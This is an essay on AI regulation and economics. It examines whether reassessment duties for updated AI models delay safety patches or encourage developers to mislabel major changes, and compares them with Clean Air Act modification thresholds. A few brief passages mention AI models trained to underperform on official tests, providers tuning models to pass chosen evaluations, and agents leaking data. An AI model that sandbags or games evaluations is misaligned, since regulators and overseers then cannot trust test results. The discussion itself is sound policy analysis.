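# Do Reassessment Duties for Updated AI Models Delay Safety Fixes or Encourage Mislabelling of Major Changes?

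## What the duties require and how often AI models change

Developers keep changing AI models after release by retraining them, rewriting the instructions that steer them and adjusting the filters around them. An assessment from launch day may therefore be out of date within a few months, and some laws require developers to assess, certify or report again once the product has changed enough. Such a requirement is a reassessment duty, and the level of change that triggers it is its modification threshold. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted such duties. Critics fear that developers may put off quick safety fixes to avoid the extra work, or describe large changes as minor ones.

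In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of its reasoning model o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. It withdrew the snapshot less than a week later because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). No reassessment duty applied to the model at the time, but if one had, it might have been hard to tell which fixes would trigger it. OpenAI could have returned to the old snapshot (as it did), tightened a filter on the model's output, added a line to its instructions, or retrained it to keep the better length without the extra flags. A version that the company has already assessed is hard to describe as a new product, while retraining produces a model that nobody has assessed. The filter and the extra instruction fall somewhere in between, because they leave the model itself alone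 but change what users receive.

The change that caused the trouble concerned answer length, and its effect on safety appeared only after release. A developer that judged the update by its purpose would have mistakenly called it minor, even acting in good faith.

### What an update can alter

A deployed AI product consists of a model and many other components. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. The same safety patch (a change made mainly to reduce a known risk) also changed the router, the component that selects which model answers each message. OpenAI had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, and it now sent many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

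Other updates do not change the weights. In January 2026, OpenAI used a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Developers also adjust how long a reasoning model works on a question before it answers. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened that time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, for a third, "Extended". It restored the third setting 25 days later, on 4 February. A reporting duty cannot work as intended when the developer does not know it has made a change.

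Developers can also change the tools a model may use. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) contain an unusually clear example of a safety patch. It applied to Claude Managed Agents, a service in which the company's Claude models carry out longer tasks on their own. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic restricted the service's web-fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the session, for instance in a user's message or a search result. This was meant to reduce the risk of data exfiltration, in which an agent leaks private information to an outside site. Two days later, Anthropic considerably widened what the same agents could do by letting them write programs that run many further agents in phases. Neither change came with a new model name, and a threshold based only on a model's weights would miss both.

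Safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, are also part of this surrounding machinery. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, groups them with other safeguards in a typology that also covers changes to the model, the wider system and human oversight. The Centre on Regulation in Europe published the paper in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. His examples show that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. An employer that uses an AI system to rank job applicants can change the system's risks by lowering the shortlist cut-off in a settings menu, without touching code or training data. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications may shift performance slightly between demographic groups.

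An update to one product can also affect another product that nobody has changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses that score to set the threshold of its ward alarms. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The recalibration probably counts as routine when judged alone, but the alarm system now receives scores from a different distribution than the one its own vendor tested it against, and it may perform worse.

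### How often the changes come

Whether a reassessment duty could fall due every week depends on which changes count. Anthropic's platform notes have entries on 30 dates in the ten weeks from 1 September to 9 November 2026. Most concern billing, administration or programming interfaces. New named models launched on five of those dates: Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Each Fable release came with a restricted-access counterpart called Mythos. On average, there was one launch date every two weeks, with gaps of 6 to 33 days.

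New models arrive less often within any single line. Successive Opus models, from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5.5, launched 42 to 73 days apart, according to the launch dates in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude apps. Haiku went almost a year without a new model.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in phases (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*). Its release notes also mix models with ordinary product changes. The Kazakh-language edition, *Шығарылым жазбалары* (2026), has four entries for 23 to 26 October, and only one is a model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The Filipino edition, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), has five entries for 10 to 13 November, and none is a new model. They include a payment wallet, a tool for changing users' email addresses and the retirement of an older voice mode.

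Smaller updates to models already in service are harder to count, but they matter most here because a safety patch will usually be one of them. In its platform notes for the ten weeks, Anthropic announced no retrained version of an existing model under its old name. The closest change, in an entry dated 3 November, was the extension of its text watermark to three older models. OpenAI's separate model log lists seven dated changes from January to 18 August 2026 to the behaviour or thinking time of a model that kept its name. Five fell between 10 January and 10 February, and the average over the whole period was about one every five weeks.

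So "weekly" is accurate for product changes of all kinds, which Anthropic made about three times a week, but named models came out less often. OpenAI announced small changes to existing models about weekly for a month, but not afterwards. The log is incomplete. It includes a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant but not the launch of GPT-5.5, and the January cut in thinking time appears only in an entry from February. Developers may also change models without announcing it, and readers can't tell from the developers' own notes how often this happens.

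### Duties to publish

The duties differ most in what they make the developer do before a change can reach users.

| Duty | Trigger | What is due, and when | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one | A public report, before or at deployment | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
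| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | A public report, before or at deployment | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Model Report under the Code of Practice | A change that undermines the earlier case for the model's safety | An updated report to the EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for breach of the underlying AI Act duties | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
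| EU, AI Act conformity assessment | An unplanned change to a high-risk system that affects its compliance, or a new intended purpose | A new assessment, before the changed system goes on the market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Of the duties whose full wording is in force, California's is the lightest. Section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The report must include a website and a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that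 leading developers usually publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

The definitions in California (2025) narrow the duty further. A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model helps with a biological weapon. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

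The law's definitions do not include "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain, in a published safety framework, how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each developer in effect sets its own threshold. A developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it cannot change the threshold quietly. It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, although a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is exempt. A developer could still openly set a high threshold and stay within it, and calling a large change insubstantial would then be consistent with the law.

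Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's statute closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (Mondaq, April 2026).

The EU's reporting duty is more demanding, and the reports go directly to a regulator. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Signatories give a Model Report to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission. The report explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable, and they revise it when that reasoning no longer holds. Developers can release the change without the Office approving the revised report.

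### The duty to pass an assessment

A conformity assessment is the EU procedure for checking a product against legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as certain safety components of regulated products. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 or Claude do not need one in their own right.

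Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for the changed system. Changes to systems that continue to learn in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the rule, uses slightly broader wording, under which a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, and lists a new operating system as an example.

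A safety patch may count as a substantial modification, because the definition does not distinguish changes that improve a system from changes that make it worse. The requirements cover accuracy and robustness, so a repaired filter that makes a system noticeably more robust arguably "affects" its compliance. Schnurr points out that the concept comes from general EU product law, where the Commission's "Blue Guide" treats a modification as substantial if it changes the nature of a hazard or raises the level of risk, and treats software repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. On that reading, which is also reasonable, most safety patches would not trigger the duty. But the Blue Guide is guidance that does not bind courts, and a patch that fixes one vulnerability can introduce another, so a provider's lawyer could not rule out the duty with much confidence.

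The burden also depends on who performs the assessment. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, assess themselves and sign a declaration. Products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices, go through an independent body. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer whose modified product needs a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

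None of these duties binds anyone yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules after technical standards and national assessment arrangements fell behind schedule. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, most evidence on how AI developers respond to reassessment duties concerns duties to publish, and it does not show that the stricter duty is harmless.

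### Why the cost differs so much

Under California's rule, a developer can release a patch the day it is ready if it publishes the report at the same time. Writing the report takes work and the developer risks a fine, but neither has to delay the patch. For a developer at the revenue threshold for "large" in California, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Where a provider must pass an assessment first, it has to delay the patch and either keep the flawed version in service or take the system down. Delaying a safety patch harms users and third parties as well as the company, whereas delaying an ordinary feature harms mainly the company.

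Large developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the assessments take time. If a developer has promised in its framework to retest every substantially modified model, a duty to publish can delay a patch almost as much as a duty to pass an assessment would. Developers also often stage their releases, trying an updated model on a random share of users first. Schnurr notes that under the AI Act it is unclear when such a trial is still development and when it is already deployment of a modified system.

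A company can still withdraw a model under either kind of duty. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, and restored it on 1 July. That took a new product out of service for 19 days, and a hospital or an employer that relies on such a system may be unable to do without it.

The heavier duty can reach the makers of general-purpose models through their customers. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model becomes the provider of a high-risk system. When the underlying model changes, the firm has to determine whether its own product has undergone a substantial modification, and it does not control when those changes happen. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its programming interface on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days to move to another model. Suppose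 the high-risk rules were already in force and a new assessment took a month. The assessment would then take up about half of that period. Schnurr argues that providers can define the first assessment broadly enough to cover such replacements. That may work for a planned successor, but it is harder for an unforeseen emergency repair.

### The two feared effects

Schnurr asks the AI Office not to read "substantial modification" so broadly that it discourages companies from improving their systems. Such deterrence occurs when a developer delays a useful change, bundles it with a later release or abandons it because of the reassessment duty. Detecting it requires the date a working fix existed, the date users received it, and a rough estimate of how long the gap would have been without the duty. That estimate can come from similar fixes that fall below the threshold, or from the same fix in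 a country without the rule. A delay alone is weak evidence of deterrence, because developers also bundle changes for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic, for example, warned its customers that code written for Haiku 4.5 could break on Haiku 5.5, and few customers want such warnings frequently.

Relabelling means describing a change that should cross the threshold as one that does not. Schnurr's worry that a permissive approach to individual updates could "hollow out" the framework is related, although a company can pass a series of small updates under a lenient rule without misdescribing any of them. Detecting relabelling requires an independent measurement of what a change did, which can be compared with the developer's description and the threshold that applied at the time. The names developers give to changes are of little help. In its log, OpenAI uses "Update" for both GPT-5.3 Instant,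 which had a new version number, and an adjustment two weeks later that reduced teaser-style phrases in the model's answers. One would also have to separate deliberate understatement from honest error, and the o4-mini snapshot may well be an example of honest error.

Delays and mislabelling can hide each other. A developer that can safely call a fix minor has no reason to delay it, so fixes may be prompt even if developers ignore the threshold for reassessment. Strict checks on how developers describe changes could reduce mislabelling but make fixes slower.

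## What economic theory predicts

A developer with a safety patch ready has three options when a reassessment duty may apply. It can declare the change and have it assessed, call the change minor and ship it at once, or hold it until the next release that is due for a full assessment anyway. Comparing the value of each option to the developer helps explain why delay and mislabelling are linked. The model below is only an illustration and uses invented figures.

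### A worked example

Suppose the patch prevents harm worth h dollars a day, counting everyone affected. The developer bears a share a of that harm through lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The next fully assessed release is T days away. Reassessment costs C and takes D days, during which the patch cannot ship. If the developer wrongly calls the change minor, the regulator catches it with probability p and fines it F. The product pF is the expected penalty, a central quantity in the enforcement theory that Polinsky and Shavell (2005) survey in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. Waiting counts as zero, and the gains from the other two options are:

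- Declare the change: a·h·(T − D) − C
- Call it minor: a·h·T − pF

If h is $100,000, a is 0.3 and T is 60 days (within the range of gaps between recent Opus models), the patch is worth $30,000 a day to the developer. If reassessment costs $1.5 million and takes 20 days, declaring the change major brings 40 days of benefit, worth $1.2 million, so the developer is $0.3 million worse off than if it had waited. Calling the change minor brings all 60 days of benefit, worth $1.8 million before the expected penalty.

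| Cost and length of reassessment | Expected penalty | Declare | Call it minor | Wait | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5m, 20 days | $0.1m | −$0.3m | $1.7m | 0 | Call it minor |
| $1.5m, 20 days | $2m | −$0.3m | −$0.2m | 0 | Wait |
| $0.2m, 2 days | $0.1m | $1.54m | $1.7m | 0 | Call it minor |
| $0.2m, 2 days | $2m | $1.54m | −$0.2m | 0 | Declare |

An expected penalty of $0.1 million corresponds to California's maximum fine of $1 million with a one in ten chance of detection. If the regulator raises the expected penalty to $2 million without changing the assessment, the developer stops mislabelling the patch but delays it instead of declaring it, so users wait 60 days for the repair. A larger fine would not help, because the developer pays no fine for either declaring or waiting.

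The outcome changes if assessment is cheaper and faster. With C at $0.2 million and D at two days, declaring yields $1.54 million and becomes the best choice once the expected penalty exceeds C + a·h·D, or $0.26 million. With a $1 million fine, the regulator would need to catch at least 26 per cent of false labels.

A developer that declares a change accepts a sure cost to avoid a possible penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed a similar choice for people who report their own harmful acts, and found that self-reporting saves enforcement resources and reduces risk. Declaring a safety patch is not an admission of harm, but the same logic suggests that a regulator with few inspectors should make declaring cheap.

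Very high fines can also give offenders a reason to spend money on avoiding detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders can do this, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. A developer that fears a large fine might keep fewer records of what an update changed, which would lower p as F rises. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, pointed out that people who report themselves have no reason to spend money on avoiding detection.

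### Which assumptions drive the result

The cost of reassessment matters most, and $1.5 million may be too high for many products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems into compliance with the whole AI Act. If the reassessment cost C were $0.4 million and the delay D were still 20 days, declaring would beat waiting by $0.8 million. But the developer would prefer declaring to mislabelling only if the expected penalty exceeded $1 million. The delay accounts for $0.6 million of that threshold, so cutting the paperwork without shortening the wait would remove less than half of the incentive to mislabel.

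Liability and reputation affect the developer's choice through a, its share of the harm. If a rises from 0.3 to just above 0.375, declaring becomes better than waiting even under the expensive assessment. At 0.6, declaring yields $0.9 million. However, a developer that suffers more from the flaw also gains more from shipping the patch at once, so the expected penalty needed to stop mislabelling rises from $1.8 million at 0.3 to $2.7 million at 0.6. Tougher liability for harm should therefore reduce delay, but it also makes mislabelling more tempting unless penalties rise too.

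The value of a probably differs between flaws. A chatbot that gives paying customers wrong answers will soon lose some of them, but a weakness that helps a stranger plan an attack may do the developer little harm until someone uses it. Competition also matters. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time software vendors took to patch a flaw depended on the other vendors that shared it, including those in different markets.

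A company that bears more of the harm from defects does not always repair more of them. *Patching the Cloud* compares vendors that run software for their customers, as most leading AI developers do, with vendors whose customers run it themselves. In its model, the hosting vendor bears a larger share of the costs of defects, yet it does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them. The worked example takes the flaw as given, so it leaves out the vendor's choice of how good to make the software before release.

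Reputation also affects F and C. A company exposed for a false label may lose customers' trust as well as having to pay the fine, while one that declares a patch must admit publicly that its safeguard was broken. How easily anyone could expose a false label is uncertain. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety evaluation. This suggests that p is low for outsiders, although regulators with access to internal records could detect more false labels.

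The example also assumes that the developer knows whether its change crosses the threshold, and that the patch works. If the patch is certain to work, the developer in the table's first row breaks the rule, but its users get the best available result, a repair on day one.

### What else a sharp threshold invites

Tax economists have already studied similar thresholds. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation*, modelled a tax that jumps when a product has more than a set amount of some characteristic. Buyers who wanted less than that amount are unaffected. Those who wanted slightly more settle for a product exactly at the threshold, and those who wanted much more pay the higher tax. Their examples include American manufacturers that avoided a tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer by making them 17.9 inches long. The economists also show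 that such thresholds can be part of the best feasible system when the government cannot set a separate rate for every product, and they expect the issue to arise in many regulations. By analogy, if some developers redesign their updates to avoid crossing a modification threshold, that does not prove the threshold should be removed.

Developers can split an update into several small ones that each fall below the threshold. Splitting suits a gradual increase in capability better than an urgent repair, because a partial fix usually leaves part of the flaw in place. A regulator could respond by periodically adding up the small changes.

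Bundling works in the opposite direction because it spreads the cost of one assessment over several fixes. Suppose the developer in the example expects a second, equally valuable fix ten days after the first. It would lose $0.3 million by declaring the first alone. If it waits ten days and declares both, each fix brings 30 days of benefit. Together these benefits are worth $1.8 million, which leaves the developer with a gain of $0.3 million after paying for the assessment. Users receive the first fix on day 30, ten days later than if the developer had declared it immediately, but a month sooner than if it had waited for the next release. Bundling can therefore delay a fix but also give the developer a reason to declare it.

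A developer can also move the change to a part of the product that the threshold does not cover. Suppose retraining would trigger the expensive assessment, but a new filter that prevents half of the harm would not. The filter earns the developer $0.9 million over 60 days with no risk of a fine, so the developer would prefer it to both declaring and waiting. The filter prevents $3 million of harm in total, while retraining would prevent $4 million after the 20-day assessment, or $2.5 million net of the assessment's cost. A partial fix released immediately can therefore be better for everybody than a full fix that needs the expensive assessment, though it is worse than a full fix under a cheaper rule.

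Thresholds based on computing power leave the most room for such moves. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this test excludes the computing a model uses when it answers, so a developer could raise a model's performance by giving it longer to think. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on specially chosen data, does count but uses little computing. In the cases in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), it took less than 10 per cent of the original training compute but could considerably change what a model did on narrow tasks.

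*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) explains that many countries let heavier or larger cars meet a weaker fuel-economy standard, which gives manufacturers a reason to make cars heavier or larger. A rule that depends on training compute or a version number likewise gives developers a reason to adjust the compute or the number. The EU's test for high-risk systems is harder to avoid this way because it depends on whether a change affects compliance, wherever in the system the change occurs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that new routing logic may matter under that test even if the original weights stay the same.

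Behavioural tests would not remove the problem either. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers based partly on measured changes in capability and behaviour, but they acknowledge that providers may tune their models to the chosen tests and let behaviour change in areas the tests don't cover. They suggest rotating the tests or keeping some secret.

### Duties that fall on a different company

As with hiring tools, the duty may fall on a firm that builds on someone else's model rather than on the model's developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this arrangement with a general developer that moves first and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

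In Laufer and colleagues' model, a safety rule can make a product less safe. Suppose a general developer and a specialist equally split revenue of four times the product's final safety level, and each has a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and the general developer earns 3. Now suppose a rule requires only the specialist to ensure that the product reaches 1.6. The general developer can earn 3.2 by adding nothing and leaving the specialist to reach the minimum, so the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off.

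*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more conditional conclusion about rules for the general developer. In its model, moderate requirements always help when the downstream firms already invest in safety. When those firms invest nothing, the requirements help if the market is not too competitive or the developer has little bargaining power. Both papers model minimum safety levels but not reassessment after a change, so they offer little evidence about delay. But their results suggest that a duty on the hiring firm may weaken the model developer's reason to test its own updates.

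### Avoidance, disagreement and false description

Splitting, bundling and changing layers need not involve any false statement. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. By their definition, such conduct must comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent, and make economic sense for the company.

A company can try to avoid regulatory duties in three ways. It may put its product outside the law's scope. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead. It may claim an exemption, as Japan did when it classed the killing of about 330 whales a year as research. Or it may aim for a category with lighter duties, as Chrysler did when it designed a small passenger vehicle to count as a light truck.

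Modification thresholds are similar to the light truck case. Under the AI Act, a company that uses someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's heavier duties if it substantially modifies that system. Yew and colleagues suggest that such a company might choose prompt-tuning, by which they mean steering the model with written instructions, over fine-tuning. The effect might be the same, but the company could more easily argue that the modification was not substantial. Their example is about a developer's customers, but the developer would have a similar motive if it wanted to avoid a new assessment.

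They present these behaviours as hypotheses and acknowledge that they had found little documentation of avoision under the Act. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act and could decide that some of the strategies are unlawful. They also liken models trained to underperform on official tests to the devices Volkswagen installed to cut emissions during testing, but the comparison fits poorly because those devices broke the law and so fail the first part of the definition.

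A developer and a regulator may also honestly disagree about whether a change is major, even if the developer has no wish to escape the duty. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) contains an example report on a fine-tuned model that recommended urgent care in 10.8 per cent of cases, down from 29.0 per cent. The report leaves open whether even so large a change in a safety-relevant behaviour requires a new conformity assessment, since Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold. A developer might argue that the original model sent too many people to hospital, while a regulator might think the fine-tuned model puts patients at risk.

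Some disagreements are about what the product is. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty to unclear definitions of the model and the system being modified. The problem is worse for agents whose behaviour changes as they work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that nobody can measure a substantial modification to an agent without first defining the boundary of its running state.

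A developer gives a false description if it knows the description is wrong or has no reasonable basis for it. A fairly clear case is a company that tells the regulator it only fixed some bugs when its engineers have recorded that the update makes the model refuse far fewer dangerous requests. Higher fines may deter such a company. They have no effect on a company that lawfully changed a prompt instead of retraining the model, and they may push more companies to do the same. For a developer that is honestly unsure, p becomes the chance that the regulator reads the rule differently, and a higher fine may persuade it to hold back a patch that needed no assessment.

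### The case for the duty

The example has so far assumed that the patch works, but some patches may do harm, a possibility that a later section examines with experiments. Suppose a share q of patches still prevents the original harm of $100,000 a day but causes new harm of $1 million a day, and nobody notices until the next full assessment, 60 days later. Suppose also that the expensive reassessment would catch every harmful patch. Requiring it is then better for society if q exceeds 6.25 per cent, despite the cost and the 20-day delay.

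Whether reassessment is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly the developer would notice a harmful patch without it. If the developer would detect and withdraw the patch after five days, reassessment is worthwhile only if more than about 54 per cent of patches are harmful. OpenAI withdrew its faulty o4-mini snapshot in less than a week, so close monitoring after release may often be the less burdensome protection. Monitoring works poorly for harm that is hard to see or impossible to reverse. A gradual bias in a hiring tool may not trigger any alarm, and five days may be too long if an update removes a safeguard against biological weapons.

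A reassessment duty can also improve the product before its first release. *Sell First, Fix Later* models a software vendor that can repair every copy of its product at little extra cost, and finds that this gives the vendor a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later. Reassessment makes later repairs more expensive, so the vendor should test more before release. In the worked example, a developer with no reassessment duty can patch a flaw on day one and bears almost none of the harm. Under the expensive duty with strict enforcement, it waits 60 days and bears $1.8 million, so it should be willing to spend up to $1.8 million more to prevent the flaw.

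But when testing misses a flaw anyway, users and third parties bear the other $4.2 million of harm during the wait. Extra testing before release is also not always desirable. The monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later* already releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The case for extra testing is stronger for AI products that can seriously harm people who never bought them, since the developer may care too little about that harm when deciding how much to test.

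### Predictions that evidence can test

If developers respond to thresholds as the theory suggests, changes should cluster just below the threshold and be scarce just above it. The cluster should move when a regulator moves the threshold, which would help to show that ordinary engineering habits are not the cause. The theory also predicts that developers will shift updates from the parts of a product that count towards the threshold to the parts that do not, and that they will do this more where the rule applies.

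Safety patches above the threshold should reach users later than similar patches below it. The gap should be larger where assessment takes longer and where people other than the developer and its customers bear most of the harm. Duties that only require a report at release should cause little delay, unless the developer has also promised to retest the model.

A change in enforcement would provide the clearest test. If a regulator raises fines or inspects more often but leaves assessment slow and expensive, false labels should become rarer and patches should take longer to arrive. If the regulator instead makes assessment quick and cheap while keeping a credible penalty, developers should declare more changes and release patches sooner.

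If the duty works as intended, assessments should sometimes stop a harmful patch that passed the developer's own tests, and products under the duty should have fewer flaws at release. If neither happens, the duty causes delay without much benefit. If patches arrive just as quickly under an expensive duty, and independent measurements confirm the developers' descriptions of them, then developers probably care more about the harm, or about their reputation for honesty, than the worked example assumes.

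## Statistical studies of modification thresholds

Economists have studied a modification threshold in American air pollution law for more than twenty years, and their results can be used to test some of the predictions above. Under New Source Review, a permitting programme in the Clean Air Act, an old power plant or factory could keep running under lenient rules until its owner made a "major modification", after which it had to meet the strict standards for new plants. "Routine maintenance, repair and replacement" did not count as a modification, so an owner who wanted to stay under the lenient rules could put off an upgrade or call it routine.

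### The threshold for old plants

Congress exempted existing plants in 1970 because it expected pollution controls to cost much less in new plants than in old ones, and it assumed that utilities would eventually replace their old plants. In 1977 it tightened the standards for new coal plants so much that they needed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from flue gas. This gave utilities a strong reason to keep their old plants open. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) reports that some generating units from the 1940s ran for years past their planned retirement.

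Congress had foreseen this problem and extended the new standards to any old plant that underwent a modification. The Act defines a modification as "any physical change" or change in operation that increases a plant's emissions. Read literally, that definition covers almost any repair, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted only changes that significantly increased net emissions. It also exempted routine work without precisely defining "routine".

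An early test came in 1987, when the Wisconsin Electric Power Company decided to overhaul five units at a 50-year-old plant it had planned to scrap (Parker, 1992). EPA decided the overhaul was not routine, and a court agreed in 1990. But the case also led EPA to relax its method of counting emissions, and from 1992 it ignored increases from growing demand for electricity. Accounts of who won therefore differ. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, stress that the court upheld EPA's view of the overhaul, while Keohane and colleagues describe the ruling as strongly favourable to the industry.

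### The lawsuits and the 20 per cent rule

EPA enforced the rule lightly until 1998. That year it announced that utilities were changing their plants without reporting the changes, and it asked several companies for records of past work. In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities on EPA's behalf. By the end of 2000, the lawsuits and an order against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority covered 46 plants. Some of the disputed projects were 15 to 20 years old. A utility that lost could be fined up to $27,500 per day of violation, and would have to close the plant or install controls costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

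The utilities protested that EPA had radically redefined routine maintenance, so that even replacing steam tubes or turbine blades might require a permit. EPA replied that it had not changed the rule and that the projects had extended the plants' lives. Duke Energy, for example, repaired or replaced 29 boilers at eight coal plants between 1988 and 2000 without applying for a review, according to Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms* (2019). The work allowed the plants to run for more hours. Duke argued that it had not modified them because their hourly emissions had not risen, but EPA measured annual emissions, which rise when a plant runs longer. The US Supreme Court ruled against Duke in 2007. In a law review article on the case, Rabinowitsh writes that plants remain subject to review under the ruling if they significantly increase their annual emissions.

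In August 2003, under a new administration, EPA tried to define "routine" with a numerical threshold. Its Equipment Replacement Provision treated replacing a part with an equivalent one as routine if it cost no more than 20 per cent of the value of the whole unit. Bushnell and Wolfram considered this threshold high enough to effectively remove the risk of having to install new controls. In principle, an owner could have renewed most of a unit in stages that each cost less than 20 per cent of its value. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, struck the provision down because the Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions, whatever the change costs. The court had already suspended the provision in December 2003, before it took effect, so nobody could observe whether projects would have clustered just below the threshold.

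### Did owners put off upgrades?

List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and 2,200 about closing them, in New York State industries other than electric power between 1980 and 1990. They compared counties that met national air quality standards with counties that did not. Complying with New Source Review usually costs more in counties that fail the standards, so if the threshold deters modifications, plants there should make fewer. List and colleagues found fewer modifications in those counties, and found that the rule did little to hasten the closure of old, dirty plants.

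Counties with dirty air differ from other counties in more than the cost of a permit, which weakens the comparison. Bushnell and Wolfram found in their 2006 draft that power-generating units in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as units of similar size and age elsewhere. They suggest that local negotiations over air quality and the value of emission rights may explain this. Similar pressures could have discouraged factory owners from modifying their plants even without New Source Review. Owners may also have made some of the missing modifications but called them maintenance, which could leave them out of a count of recorded modifications.

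To study how coal plants reacted to the enforcement drive, Bushnell and Wolfram used plants that already had scrubbers as a control group, rather than comparing counties. The owners of these plants had little to fear from triggering New Source Review because they had already installed the most expensive equipment it could require. If enforcement deterred upgrades, spending at plants without scrubbers should therefore have fallen relative to the control group between 1998 and 2002. Units with scrubbers were larger and younger, but Bushnell and Wolfram could partly correct for this by comparing units of similar size and age.

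Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) report in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* that stricter enforcement reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants. They found no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions, and in an earlier draft they found none on operating costs or fuel efficiency.

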